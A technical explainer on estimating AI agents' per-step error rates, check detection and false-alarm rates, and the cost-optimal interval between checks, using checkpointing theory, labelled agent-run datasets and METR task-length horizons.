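# Estimating per-step error rates, detection probabilities and check costs for agent runs

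## The numbers a decision about checks requires

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. In each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or an accounting program, reads the result, and chooses the next action. A long task can take hundreds of steps. Later steps build on earlier ones, so an early mistake tends to spoil what follows. People who run agents therefore add checks. A check is any test of one or more steps. A program, a model acting as judge, or a person performs the check and either accepts the work or sends it back.

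Checking every step is expensive. In the experiments in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks with no verifier and 76.0% with a verifier choosing among five candidate actions at every step, at 2.32 times the total cost. But *Sherlock* (2025), which studies workflows made of several model calls, notes that a single check on the last output misses the chance to correct an early stage before later stages use its output. The cheapest arrangement usually lies between these two, and finding it requires estimates of how often a step goes wrong, how often a check catches the error, how often a check flags correct work, and what a check costs.

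### A run as a chain of steps

A useful example is the ledger reconciliation task that Anchan and Sen (2026) built for their experiments in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. The agent starts from a balance of 50,000, reads one transaction at a time, and reports the new balance after each. A transaction may be a deposit, a withdrawal, a percentage fee, a hold that sets money aside, the release of an earlier hold, or the reversal of an earlier deposit or withdrawal. Releases and reversals give only the identifier of the earlier transaction, so the agent has to look back to find the amount.

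A step in an agent's run is usually one model call with the tool call and result that follow. In the ledger, each transaction is one step. The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that a step goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right.

The condition at the end of that definition greatly affects the estimate. Anchan and Sen ran the ledger on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, with a fresh copy of the agent taking over every five transactions. Fee steps failed 7% of the time in the first ten transactions and 72% of the time after the fiftieth. But a fee is a percentage of the balance, so once the balance is wrong, every later fee is wrong even if the agent does the arithmetic perfectly. Where the preceding balance was right, 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones failed, about 5.5% in both cases. ε for fee steps is therefore 5.5%. Most of the failures behind the 72% figure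 were inherited errors, so using it in a formula for placing checks would lead to checking far too often.

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In a separate experiment, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic word problems preceded by up to about 63,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. At the greatest length, the model got the number wrong 6% of the time. The rate rises to 29.5% if omitting the answer line in the requested format also counts as an error. The higher rate applies when the next step in the run is a program that looks for the answer line and stops without it. The lower rate applies when a person reads the output, since they would hardly notice the missing line.

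The same agent's error rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose ε is 0.05 per transaction. The error rate per block of five transactions is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. If each transaction takes two model calls, the rate per call is about 0.025. The hazard extends the idea of ε to any scale of progress, such as steps or minutes of human working time. With a constant hazard β per step, the chance of completing k steps without an error is e^(−βk), so β = −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.0513 here. If a bookkeeper would take two minutes over each transaction, the hazard is about 0.026 per minute of human work.

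A run can succeed despite an error if the agent recovers from it. Suppose the agent enters a deposit of 830 as 380 at transaction 4, notices at transaction 9 and corrects the balance, then releases the wrong hold at transaction 14 and never notices. Transaction 4 is the first error, the earliest step that is wrong. Transaction 14 is a fatal error, one the agent does not recover from, so the run fails. It is also the decisive error, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Fatal and decisive errors often coincide, but not always. If the agent also miscalculates a fee at transaction 17, the errors at 14 and 17 are both fatal, and correcting transaction 14 makes the run succeed only if the agent then reworks the later steps and gets the fee right. Whenever agents repair some of their own mistakes, counting first errors gives a higher rate than counting fatal ones.

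### Detection, false alarms and price

The detection probability, d, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of faulty items that a check flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct items that it flags. Both need a unit, as ε does, because checking a block of five transactions is a different task from checking one.

Many evaluations instead report precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty. Precision depends on how common faults are. A check with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, run on 1,000 ledger transactions of which 50 are wrong, flags 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so its precision is 30%. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same check would have a precision of 67%. A precision figure from one set of runs is therefore a poor guide to another set with a different error rate, unless the evaluation also reports d and f.

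The check cost, c, is the cost of one check divided by the cost of one ordinary step, in tokens, money or time, whichever matters. The check interval, k, is the number of steps between two checks. Every quantity except k, which is chosen, has to be measured.

### The cheapest interval between perfect checks

In the simplest arrangement, a perfect check (d = 1, f = 0) runs after every k steps. If all k steps are right, the agent saves its state and continues; otherwise, it returns to the last saved state and redoes all k steps.

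One attempt at a segment costs k + c, counted in steps. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, because all k steps have to be right. The average number of attempts until one succeeds is the reciprocal of that probability, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the k steps gained, gives

cost per step = (1 + c/k)(1 − ε)^(−k).

The left factor falls as k grows, because each check serves more steps. The right factor rises, because longer segments fail more often and there is more to redo. To find the balance, take the logarithm of the cost, which is log(1 + c/k) + βk. Its slope is zero where β = c / [k(k + c)], that is, where k² + ck = c/β. The positive solution is

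k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), with β = −log(1 − ε).

The logarithm is convex in k, so it has only one minimum, and the best whole number is one of the two neighbours of k* (or 1, if k* is below 1). When ε and cε are both small, k* is close to √(c/ε). Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved the formula in this form for language-model agents.

For a ledger of 20 transactions with ε = 0.05 and a check that costs as much as a step (c = 1), k* is about 3.9. The approximation √(c/ε) gives 4.5.

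| Steps between checks (k) | Average attempts per segment | Cost per step | Cost of the whole ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.66 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.53 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.84 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 2.79 | 2.93 | 58.6 |

Checking every four steps costs about 1.53 step-costs per step. Without checks, the ledger would cost 20 step-costs in total, but only 36% of ledgers would be correct. Checking every five steps costs about the same as checking every four, so choosing between them may not require precise inputs.

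Any unit works here as long as ε and c share it. With two model calls per transaction, counting calls instead of transactions halves β and doubles c, so k* is 7.9 calls, the same 3.9 transactions as before. Mixing units gives the wrong k*. For example, combining an error rate per call with a check cost per transaction gives 5.8 calls, or 2.9 transactions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each run was a chain of 16 steps, and in each step the model multiplied a number by a constant, added another and kept the last sixteen digits. They estimated ε at 0.049 from separate calibration runs, used a program as a perfect check, and set the check's cost, c, themselves. For c = 1, the formula predicted a best interval of 4 steps and a cost of 24.4 per chain; the measured cost was 24.2, with a 95% interval of 22.3 to 26.3. For c = 4 and c = 16, the tested interval with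 the lowest cost was again the predicted one, 8 and 16 steps respectively. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when its inputs are right, but the task was about as favourable as possible, with near-identical steps and an infallible check.

The square-root rule comes from computer checkpointing, which means saving a long job's state so that it can resume after a crash instead of starting over. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, approximated the best interval between saves as √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures). For an IBM 360/50 that took 15 seconds to save and ran 14.72 hours between failures, this came to 21 minutes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, extended the rule to machines that fail so often that Young's approximation is inaccurate.

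Young's formula has a 2 under the root that √(c/ε) lacks because operators notice a crash at once, so the job loses half an interval on average. A wrong balance stays in the ledger until a check finds it, and then the whole segment has to be discarded. Computer scientists call this a silent error. Sun (2015), in *Resilient Algorithms for Coping with Silent Errors*, gives √(2C/λ) for crashes and √((V + C)/λ) for silent errors, where C is the cost of saving, V the cost of verifying and λ the error rate. If C is close to zero for an agent, the second expression is √(c/ε). Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, explain that the check has to come before the save because otherwise the saved state may already contain the error, and nobody knows which older state is sound.

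Some agent errors fall between the two, such as a bad file path that causes a visible failure three steps later. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) recovers Young's formula for delayed detection, provided the delay is short compared with the time between errors. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) report that if the delay is very long, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the delay.

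### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some errors and flag some correct work. The checkpointing literature offers limited help with false alarms. Sun's analysis of imperfect checks allows for missed errors but assumes that every alarm is genuine, and Sun notes that the effect of dropping this assumption is not well understood.

For a single step the calculation is short. The agent attempts the step, a check looks at the result, and the agent tries again until the check accepts. An attempt is wrong and accepted with probability ε(1 − d). It is right and accepted with probability (1 − ε)(1 − f). So the accepted step is wrong with probability

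ε(1 − d) / [ε(1 − d) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)].

With ε = 0.05, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is 0.01/0.865, or 1.2%. A 20-transaction ledger is then correct 79% of the time, against 36% without checks. The denominator is the probability that an attempt passes the check, so the agent needs 1/0.865 = 1.16 attempts per step, and with c = 1 each accepted step costs 2.31. Setting f to zero would lower the cost to 2.08 but the error rate only to 1.0%, so in this range false alarms mainly affect the cost, while missed errors mainly affect whether the result is correct.

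When a check accepts a step, it multiplies the odds that the step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This lowers the odds only if d is greater than f, so a judge that flags right and wrong steps equally often only adds cost. If several checks of the same attempt err independently and all must accept, the factor applies once for each check, but each added check also makes it more likely that a correct attempt is rejected.

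A low-cost, imperfect check on every step can also be combined with a higher-cost check on whole segments. Zhao and colleagues give a calculated example with ε = 0.05, a step check with d = 0.99, f = 0.05 and a cost of 0.2, and a perfect segment check with a cost of 2. With only the segment check, the best interval is about 5 steps, and the cost is 1.81 per step. With only step checks, each step needs two of them to keep the failure rate of a 1,020-step run under 5%, and the cost is 1.63 per step. With one check on each step and a segment check every 51 steps, the cost is 1.41 per step, and every finished run is correct.

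### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next step or on a retry. But an agent that has misunderstood what a hold is will get every hold wrong, however often it retries, and a judge that keeps flagging the same correct answer can trap the agent in a loop. Young conceded that computer failures cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they have not.

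They also assume constant rates, with the same ε at every step and in every run. If half of all ledgers are easy (ε = 0.01) and half are hard (ε = 0.09), the average is still 0.05. Without checks, 48% of 20-step ledgers then come out right instead of 36%, but with a single check at the end the average cost per step rises from 2.9 to 4.1, because the hard ledgers need so many attempts. Even in the controlled chains of Zhao and colleagues, error rates varied sharply from one state of the chain to another. The researchers also proved that if ε stays within known limits whatever has happened before, the cost stays within the values that the formula gives at those limits. Knowing only the average error rate doesn't guarantee this. For ε between 0.03 and 0.07, with c = 1 and k = 4, the cost is between 1.41 and 1.67 per step.

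A further assumption is that the agent never corrects its own errors, so the first error makes the run fail unless a check catches it. If agents correct many of their errors before the next check, ε overstates the risk and k* is too short.

The constant-rate assumption extends to the checks. The formulas give d and f one value each, regardless of the kind of error, but Zhao and colleagues found that their model-based verifier responded differently to naturally wrong answers than to answers they had deliberately corrupted. The cost formula also treats c as fixed, although a judge that reads the whole segment costs more as the segment grows. If that cost is strictly proportional to segment length, the best interval between checks falls to one step.

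Finally, k* applies when the agent redoes the entire rejected segment, but a person would often do something else. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a user who sees a wrong result goes through the segment step by step and corrects the first error, and the agent redoes only what comes after. This saves rework but adds search time, so the best interval is no longer k*. The authors compute the new interval with a separate algorithm that works backwards from the end of the task.

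## Error rates from labelled recordings of runs

The most direct way to estimate ε is to record an agent's runs, have people read the recordings, and count the mistakes. Agent software usually logs every model call, tool call and result anyway, so recording takes little extra work. Reading is slow, and researchers have limited it in two ways. Some label every step in a sample of runs. Others read only failed runs and label one step in each, the decisive error. The second method cannot give an error rate on its own, because a rate also requires counting the steps where an error could have happened but did not.

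### From labels to a rate

The estimate of ε is the number of first errors divided by the number of steps at risk. A step is at risk if all earlier steps in the run were right. A run whose first error comes at step 12 contributes one error and 12 steps at risk, and its later steps are not counted. A run with no error contributes all its steps and no error.

This ratio is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of ε that makes the observed labels most probable. With m first errors in S steps at risk and a constant ε, the probability of the labels is ε^m(1 − ε)^(S − m). The logarithm of this probability is greatest where m/ε = (S − m)/(1 − ε), which gives ε = m/S.

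Suppose that of 100 runs, 60 succeed over 30 steps each, and 40 have a fatal first error, at step 12 on average. The successful runs contribute 1,800 steps at risk and the failed ones 480, so the per-step error rate is ε = 40/2,280 ≈ 0.018. With only 40 errors, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 0.013 to 0.024.

The failed runs alone would give 40/480 = 0.083, almost five times as much. This figure is one divided by the average position of the error, and it would be the same however reliable the agent was. If a further 900 runs had succeeded, ε would be 40/29,280, or 0.0014, and the failed runs would still give 0.083. Failed runs can therefore show where errors fall but not how often they occur. Using the wrong rate would also make checks too frequent. With a perfect check that costs as much as a step, the interval formula gives about 7 steps for the right rate and 3 for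 the wrong one. Checking every 3 steps would raise the cost from 1.29 to 1.41 step-costs per step.

An analyst can collect more failures than successes as long as someone records the proportions. For example, the analyst could keep all 40 failed runs and a random six of the 60 successful ones, then count each step in those six runs ten times.

The example counts only fatal errors, so a successful run has none by definition, and the estimate requires only its length. Estimating the rate of first errors of any kind takes more work, because an agent may make a mistake in a successful run and repair it, and someone has to read the run to find that mistake.

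Outcomes and run lengths alone narrow the fatal rate considerably. If the 40 failed runs also lasted 30 steps and nobody had read them, each fatal error could lie anywhere from step 1 to step 30. The rate would then be between 40/3,000 and 40/1,840, or 0.013 to 0.022. Labels narrow that range and show whether the rate changes along the run. To find the rate at each step t, the analyst divides the number of first errors at that step by the number of runs that reached it without one. If 10 of the 40 errors came at step 1, the rate there would be 10/100 = 0.10 and the average over the remaining steps would be 30/2,180 = 0.014, so the overall average of 0.018 would be a poor estimate for either part of the run.

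### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 step labels on 1,000 runs. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool call in it. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks from four existing test sets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA tasks require research on the open web. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a company's rules.

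Annotators gave each step one of three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example when the agent misreads a tool's output or repeats a failed action unchanged. A step gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that returns a "not found" page. When estimating ε, it is best to count a 0 as a correct step because, although it uses resources, it leaves no error for later steps to build on.

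Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because most steps in many runs are plainly correct. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. It is 0.767 here, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. The annotators could also see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, it matched the original labels on 84% of steps, so the models' labels probably had some effect, but it seems modest.

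The share of steps labelled −1 is much higher than ε because Fan and colleagues applied an error-propagation rule. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. Inherited errors also inflated the failure rate of late fee steps in Anchan and Sen's ledger. The first four columns of the table below give the published figures, and the last two are calculated from them. The fatal error rate is a range because the fatal error could have occurred at any step of a failed run.

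| Task set | Runs (failed / successful) | Average steps (failed / successful) | Harmful steps (failed / successful) | Harmful steps, all runs | Fatal errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89 / 161 | 5.2 / 2.7 | 64.6% / 14.0% | 40% | 10–17% |
| GAIA | 167 / 83 | 7.8 / 4.0 | 62.6% / 12.4% | 52% | 10–33% |
| BFCL | 148 / 102 | 9.6 / 11.5 | 31.9% / 3.8% | 19% | 6–11% |
| τ²-Bench | 124 / 126 | 15.8 / 12.6 | 48.0% / 8.0% | 30% | 3.5–7% |

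On τ²-Bench, 30% of all steps are harmful, but at most about 7% of the steps at risk introduce the error that makes the run fail. This calculation assumes that every failed run contains one fatal error by the agent. The position of that error matters most for GAIA, where two thirds of the runs failed and the successful ones were short, so GAIA has the widest range. In successful runs, between 4% and 14% of steps are harmful, so agents sometimes make mistakes and still finish the task.

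The step at which the first error occurs varies by task. On HotpotQA and GAIA, Fan and colleagues found many first errors at step 1, often because the agent wrote a malformed tool call or never formed a workable search strategy. On τ²-Bench, first errors tend to come later, when the agent breaks a company rule or misreads a new request from the customer. A constant per-step error rate ε fits neither pattern well. A cheap check of the first step would be more useful on the question-answering tasks than the average rate suggests.

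Comparing models by their share of harmful steps can also mislead. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tends to give up early on hard tasks, before many harmful steps accumulate. If an agent makes its first error at step 3 and stops there, a third of its steps are harmful. If another agent makes its first error at the same step but builds on the mistake until step 15, the share is 87%. Dividing first errors by steps at risk gives an error rate of one in three for both.

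These rates come from a particular mix of 2025 models and from tasks that the researchers chose to be as varied as possible. Someone with a different agent should use the same method to measure that agent's error rates.

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked each error in a run and gave its type and severity. The 148 runs, on GAIA questions and software bugs from the SWE-Bench Lite test set, contain 841 errors, or 5.68 per run. At least one error occurs in 575 of the 1,987 spans (29%). A span is one logged operation, such as a model or tool call, so a step may cover more than one span.

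The 29% is even further from an estimate of ε than the harmful share in *AgentProcessBench*, because it includes errors after the first and errors as small as a formatting slip. For the software tasks, the researchers had also added restrictions to the agent's instructions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) adds that TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked an error at the model call and sometimes at the tool call, even for related problems, and that some error types overlap. "Goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", for example, are hard to tell apart. TRAIL is useful for learning what kinds of mistakes occur together in a run. To get a rate from it, an analyst would have to decide which errors are serious enough to count, find the first of them in each run, and discard everything after it.

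### Labelling only the decisive error

Labelling one step per failed run produces less information, but it makes labelling long runs feasible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used collection of runs labelled this way. It holds 184 logs of failed attempts at GAIA questions and AssistantBench's time-consuming web tasks. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which one agent directs four others.

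To judge whether an error is decisive, the annotator imagines correcting it while the earlier steps stay as they were and the later steps proceed correctly. If several errors qualify, the annotator labels the earliest. Three experts spent 84.3 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

The thought experiment is hard to apply. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, point out that annotators have no certified correct action to substitute for the wrong one and cannot regenerate the rest of the run. The definition itself is also a problem. If all later steps are assumed to proceed correctly, then correcting even a harmless slip at step 2 leads to success, because the fatal mistake at step 10 disappears too. Taken literally, the rule would always pick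 the first error. Annotators avoid this by judging which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure, but they can disagree about that. For their own 88 failed runs, Yeh and colleagues dropped the thought experiment and labelled every step with an uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, applied the decisive-error label to longer runs. Their collection, TrajErrBench, has 400 failed runs from τ²-Bench and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding software tasks. The τ²-Bench runs average 29.3 steps and the SWE-Bench Pro runs 119.7. Three annotators labelled each run, with instructions to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected, and a step became the label if at least two of them chose it. They agreed very well on τ²-Bench (κ = 0.91) and less well on SWE-Bench Pro (κ = 0.67).

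The κ for SWE-Bench Pro overstates agreement because the researchers first dropped 24 of the 110 annotated runs, those on which no two annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs and never on the dropped 24, so agreement across all 110 is about 52%. Two careful readers who know which tests failed therefore name the same step only about half the time on software runs of this length. The dropped runs probably had the most tangled errors, so the error positions in the published set may not be typical either.

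A run can contain several errors, and annotators have to decide which one to label. In one τ²-Bench run, a customer wants to change a flight booking, and to upgrade if it costs no more than $200. At step 9 the agent ignores the hours the customer gave when it searches for flights, but finds a suitable one anyway. At step 13 it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class for the whole booking. The payments then fail repeatedly, and the agent hands the customer over to a person. The human label is step 25, but an estimate of the rate of first errors of any kind should use step 9.

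In that example, the agent's mistakes are all at odd-numbered steps because messages from the customer and the tools take up the even ones. *AgentProcessBench* counts only the agent's messages, which probably explains much of why its failed τ²-Bench runs average 15.8 steps, compared with 29.3 in TrajErrBench. Comparing per-step error rates from the two collections would therefore require roughly doubling the TrajErrBench rate or halving the *AgentProcessBench* one.

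Qi and colleagues found decisive errors mostly in the middle and later parts of the runs. Agents on both test sets begin by gathering information, from the customer or from the code, and then commit to a course of action. That suggests placing a check at the point of commitment. But the collection contains no successful runs, so we can't estimate from it how many sound commitments such a check would have to examine for each bad one.

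### First deviations and decisive steps

A failed run usually contains many more errors than the decisive one. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and a similar collection, and counted a step as an error only if all three marked it. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agent later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect on later steps. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a step was wrong (κ = 0.54) and less on what happened to the error afterwards (κ = 0.38), so the percentages are rough. They still show that agents repair many of their mistakes even in runs that fail.

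In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied how far the decisive step lies from the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result, and compared it with the step that humans had labelled decisive. The two coincided in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. In 37 the origin came earlier, by a median of 3 steps, usually because a plan or a list of supposed facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. In the remaining 11 the origin came later. In most of these, the agents repaired a real error at the labelled step and then failed because of another one.

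The origin was early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, whereas errors in TrajErrBench came late. Differences in the tasks and the definition may explain this. The Who&When tasks are research questions, where the first plan can already contain a wrong assumption. Wang and colleagues also used a language model, Claude, as the annotator and report no check of its records against a second human reading. Many origins were close to the human labels, which is some reassurance, but in long runs the two were within one step of each other only 45% of the time.

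A disagreement of this size barely changes the average rate. If 42% of the 40 errors in the 100-run example really began three steps earlier, the steps at risk would fall from 2,280 to about 2,230, and ε would rise from 0.0175 to 0.0179. The change is small because most of the steps at risk come from successful runs, which have no error to misplace. The exact position matters much more for deciding where to put a check. A check on the decisive step comes too late to stop the agent from building on a bad plan, and an early check on the plan may have little to compare it with.

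Wang and colleagues also found failures with a cause besides the agents' decisions. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs. An agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash. If none did, the run should enter the estimate as a recording that broke off, with its steps up to the crash counted as at risk and no error added. Counting such crashes as agent errors would inflate ε and lead to more checks on steps that were not at fault.

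### Language models as labellers

Labelling 40 failed runs takes about 18 hours at 27 minutes per log, and has to be repeated whenever the agent changes. Many researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the decisive step. In 2025 the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the exact step in 14.2% of the Who&When logs. Accuracy has risen since. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model first write down how the task should go, then trace which suspicious steps introduced an error and which only inherited one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations of a small open-weight model to score how suspicious each step is, and passes suspicion from later steps back to the earlier steps they drew on. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the labelled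 step.

| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted directly (Qi and colleagues) | 46.8% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| TRAJDEBUG (Qi and colleagues) | 48.4% | 22.4% | 52.8% | 24.4% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% | – | – |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% | – | – |

The SOAP results, from October 2026, are the highest for Magentic-One, but they come from a held-out half of the data that includes only 29 Magentic-One runs. SOAP's 34.5% is therefore about ten correct answers, and its lead over FALAT could easily be luck. SOAP also needed some labelled runs to choose its settings. The assembled teams look easier largely because their runs are short. They average about nine steps, compared with more than fifty for Magentic-One.

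Answers often miss the labelled step by more than a few steps. Even when Rafi and colleagues counted any answer within five steps of the label as correct, their best result on Magentic-One was 53.4%. Success with artificial errors does not carry over to natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found 90.9% of the faults researchers had planted in the runs of Who&When Pro, but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in a collection of natural failures.

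None of these methods used the right answer to the task. Someone calibrating an error rate on past runs often has that answer, and it helps a great deal. Before people labelled TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues gave three models the full task specification and the details of what had failed, such as the failing software tests. With this information, GPT-5.4 matched the final human label in 55.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs, against 10.5% when given only the run and the fact that the run had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate on τ²-Bench rose from 52.5% to 76.8%. Some of the gain may be spurious, because the annotators saw the models' suggestions before they decided. Even so, 55.8% is not far below the 66.7% agreement between two people on the same runs. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

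That is probably good enough for estimating the average rate of fatal errors. If a model placed every one of the 40 errors in the example five steps too late, the estimate would fall from 0.018 to 0.016, which is well within the existing uncertainty from chance. A model that misplaces an error will probably place it too late because, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues observe, a failed retry is more conspicuous than the plausible wrong input that led to it. But a model's answer is too unreliable for choosing the exact step to check unless a person reviews it. Even when Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 name a set of suspicious steps in each Who&When run instead of one, the set contained the labelled step in only 27.5% of runs.

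The rate of first errors of any kind is the hardest to estimate automatically, because the model must also read the successful runs, which contain few errors but many steps it could wrongly flag. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 1,800 steps in the 60 successful runs, it adds up to 18 false errors to the 40 real ones. Fan and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, with models too often labelling harmful steps as correct. An analyst who uses model labels to estimate this rate therefore needs a sample labelled by people to measure both kinds of mistake and correct the rate for them.

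## Error rates from curves of success against task length

Finding the errors in a run takes a careful reader, but a program can often check within seconds whether the run succeeded. Outcomes alone can give an error rate if the tasks vary in length, because how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer indicates how often the agent makes an error it does not recover from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes such outcomes for individual runs, and several researchers have used them to estimate hazards.

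### How METR measures a horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time a person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every run.

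To each agent's outcomes the researchers fitted the curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b),

where S(t) is the chance of success at a task of length t. T50 is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b determines how steeply success falls. With b = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic, because it is a logistic function of the logarithm of t.

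The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons soon grew too long to measure reliably with the existing tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned on its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

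These figures apply to tasks with a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. An error rate estimated from the horizon would be far too low for such work.

### From a horizon to a rate per step

The simplest way to turn a horizon into an error rate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord proposed a constant hazard per minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the horizon as its half-life:

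S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The rate is ln 2/T50, where T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A T50 of two hours therefore gives a rate of 0.693/120 = 0.0058 per human-minute.

Converting the hazard per human-minute to a hazard per step requires the number of steps the agent takes, which has to come from its logs. If the agent takes 60 steps on a task that takes a person two hours, each step covers two human-minutes, and the hazard is about 0.012 per step. With a perfect check that costs as much as a step, the best interval between checks is about 9 steps. For a horizon of 40 hours, the hazard is 0.00029 per human-minute. If the agent takes 600 steps on a 40-hour task, the hazard is 0.0012 per step, and the best interval is about 29 steps.

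This rate covers only fatal errors, because METR records only whether the finished work passes, so it can be far below a rate from labelled steps. It also includes failures that have no wrong step in the usual sense. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the agent had given up too early in 16 of them. Checks on intermediate steps would do little to prevent those failures, but checking that the work is complete before the agent stops might prevent some.

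The number of human-minutes a task takes depends on who does it. On a set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A company that times its tasks on experienced staff and then applies METR's hazard per minute could underestimate the chance of failure several times over, because a job that takes its staff ten minutes might take a contractor an hour or two.

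The measured times are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The hazard changes by the same factor, and the best check interval changes by a factor of about 1.5 because it depends on the square root of the hazard. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

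Someone with outcomes from their own agent can estimate its error rate without human task times. Under a constant hazard, the error rate per step is −ln(success rate) divided by the number of steps in a complete run. For the τ²-Bench runs in *AgentProcessBench*, this gives −ln(0.504)/12.6 = 0.054, or 5.4% per step, which is within the range of 3.5% to 7% that the runs' outcomes and lengths allow. The calculation assumes that the failed tasks would have needed about as many steps as the successful ones, but they may well have needed more.

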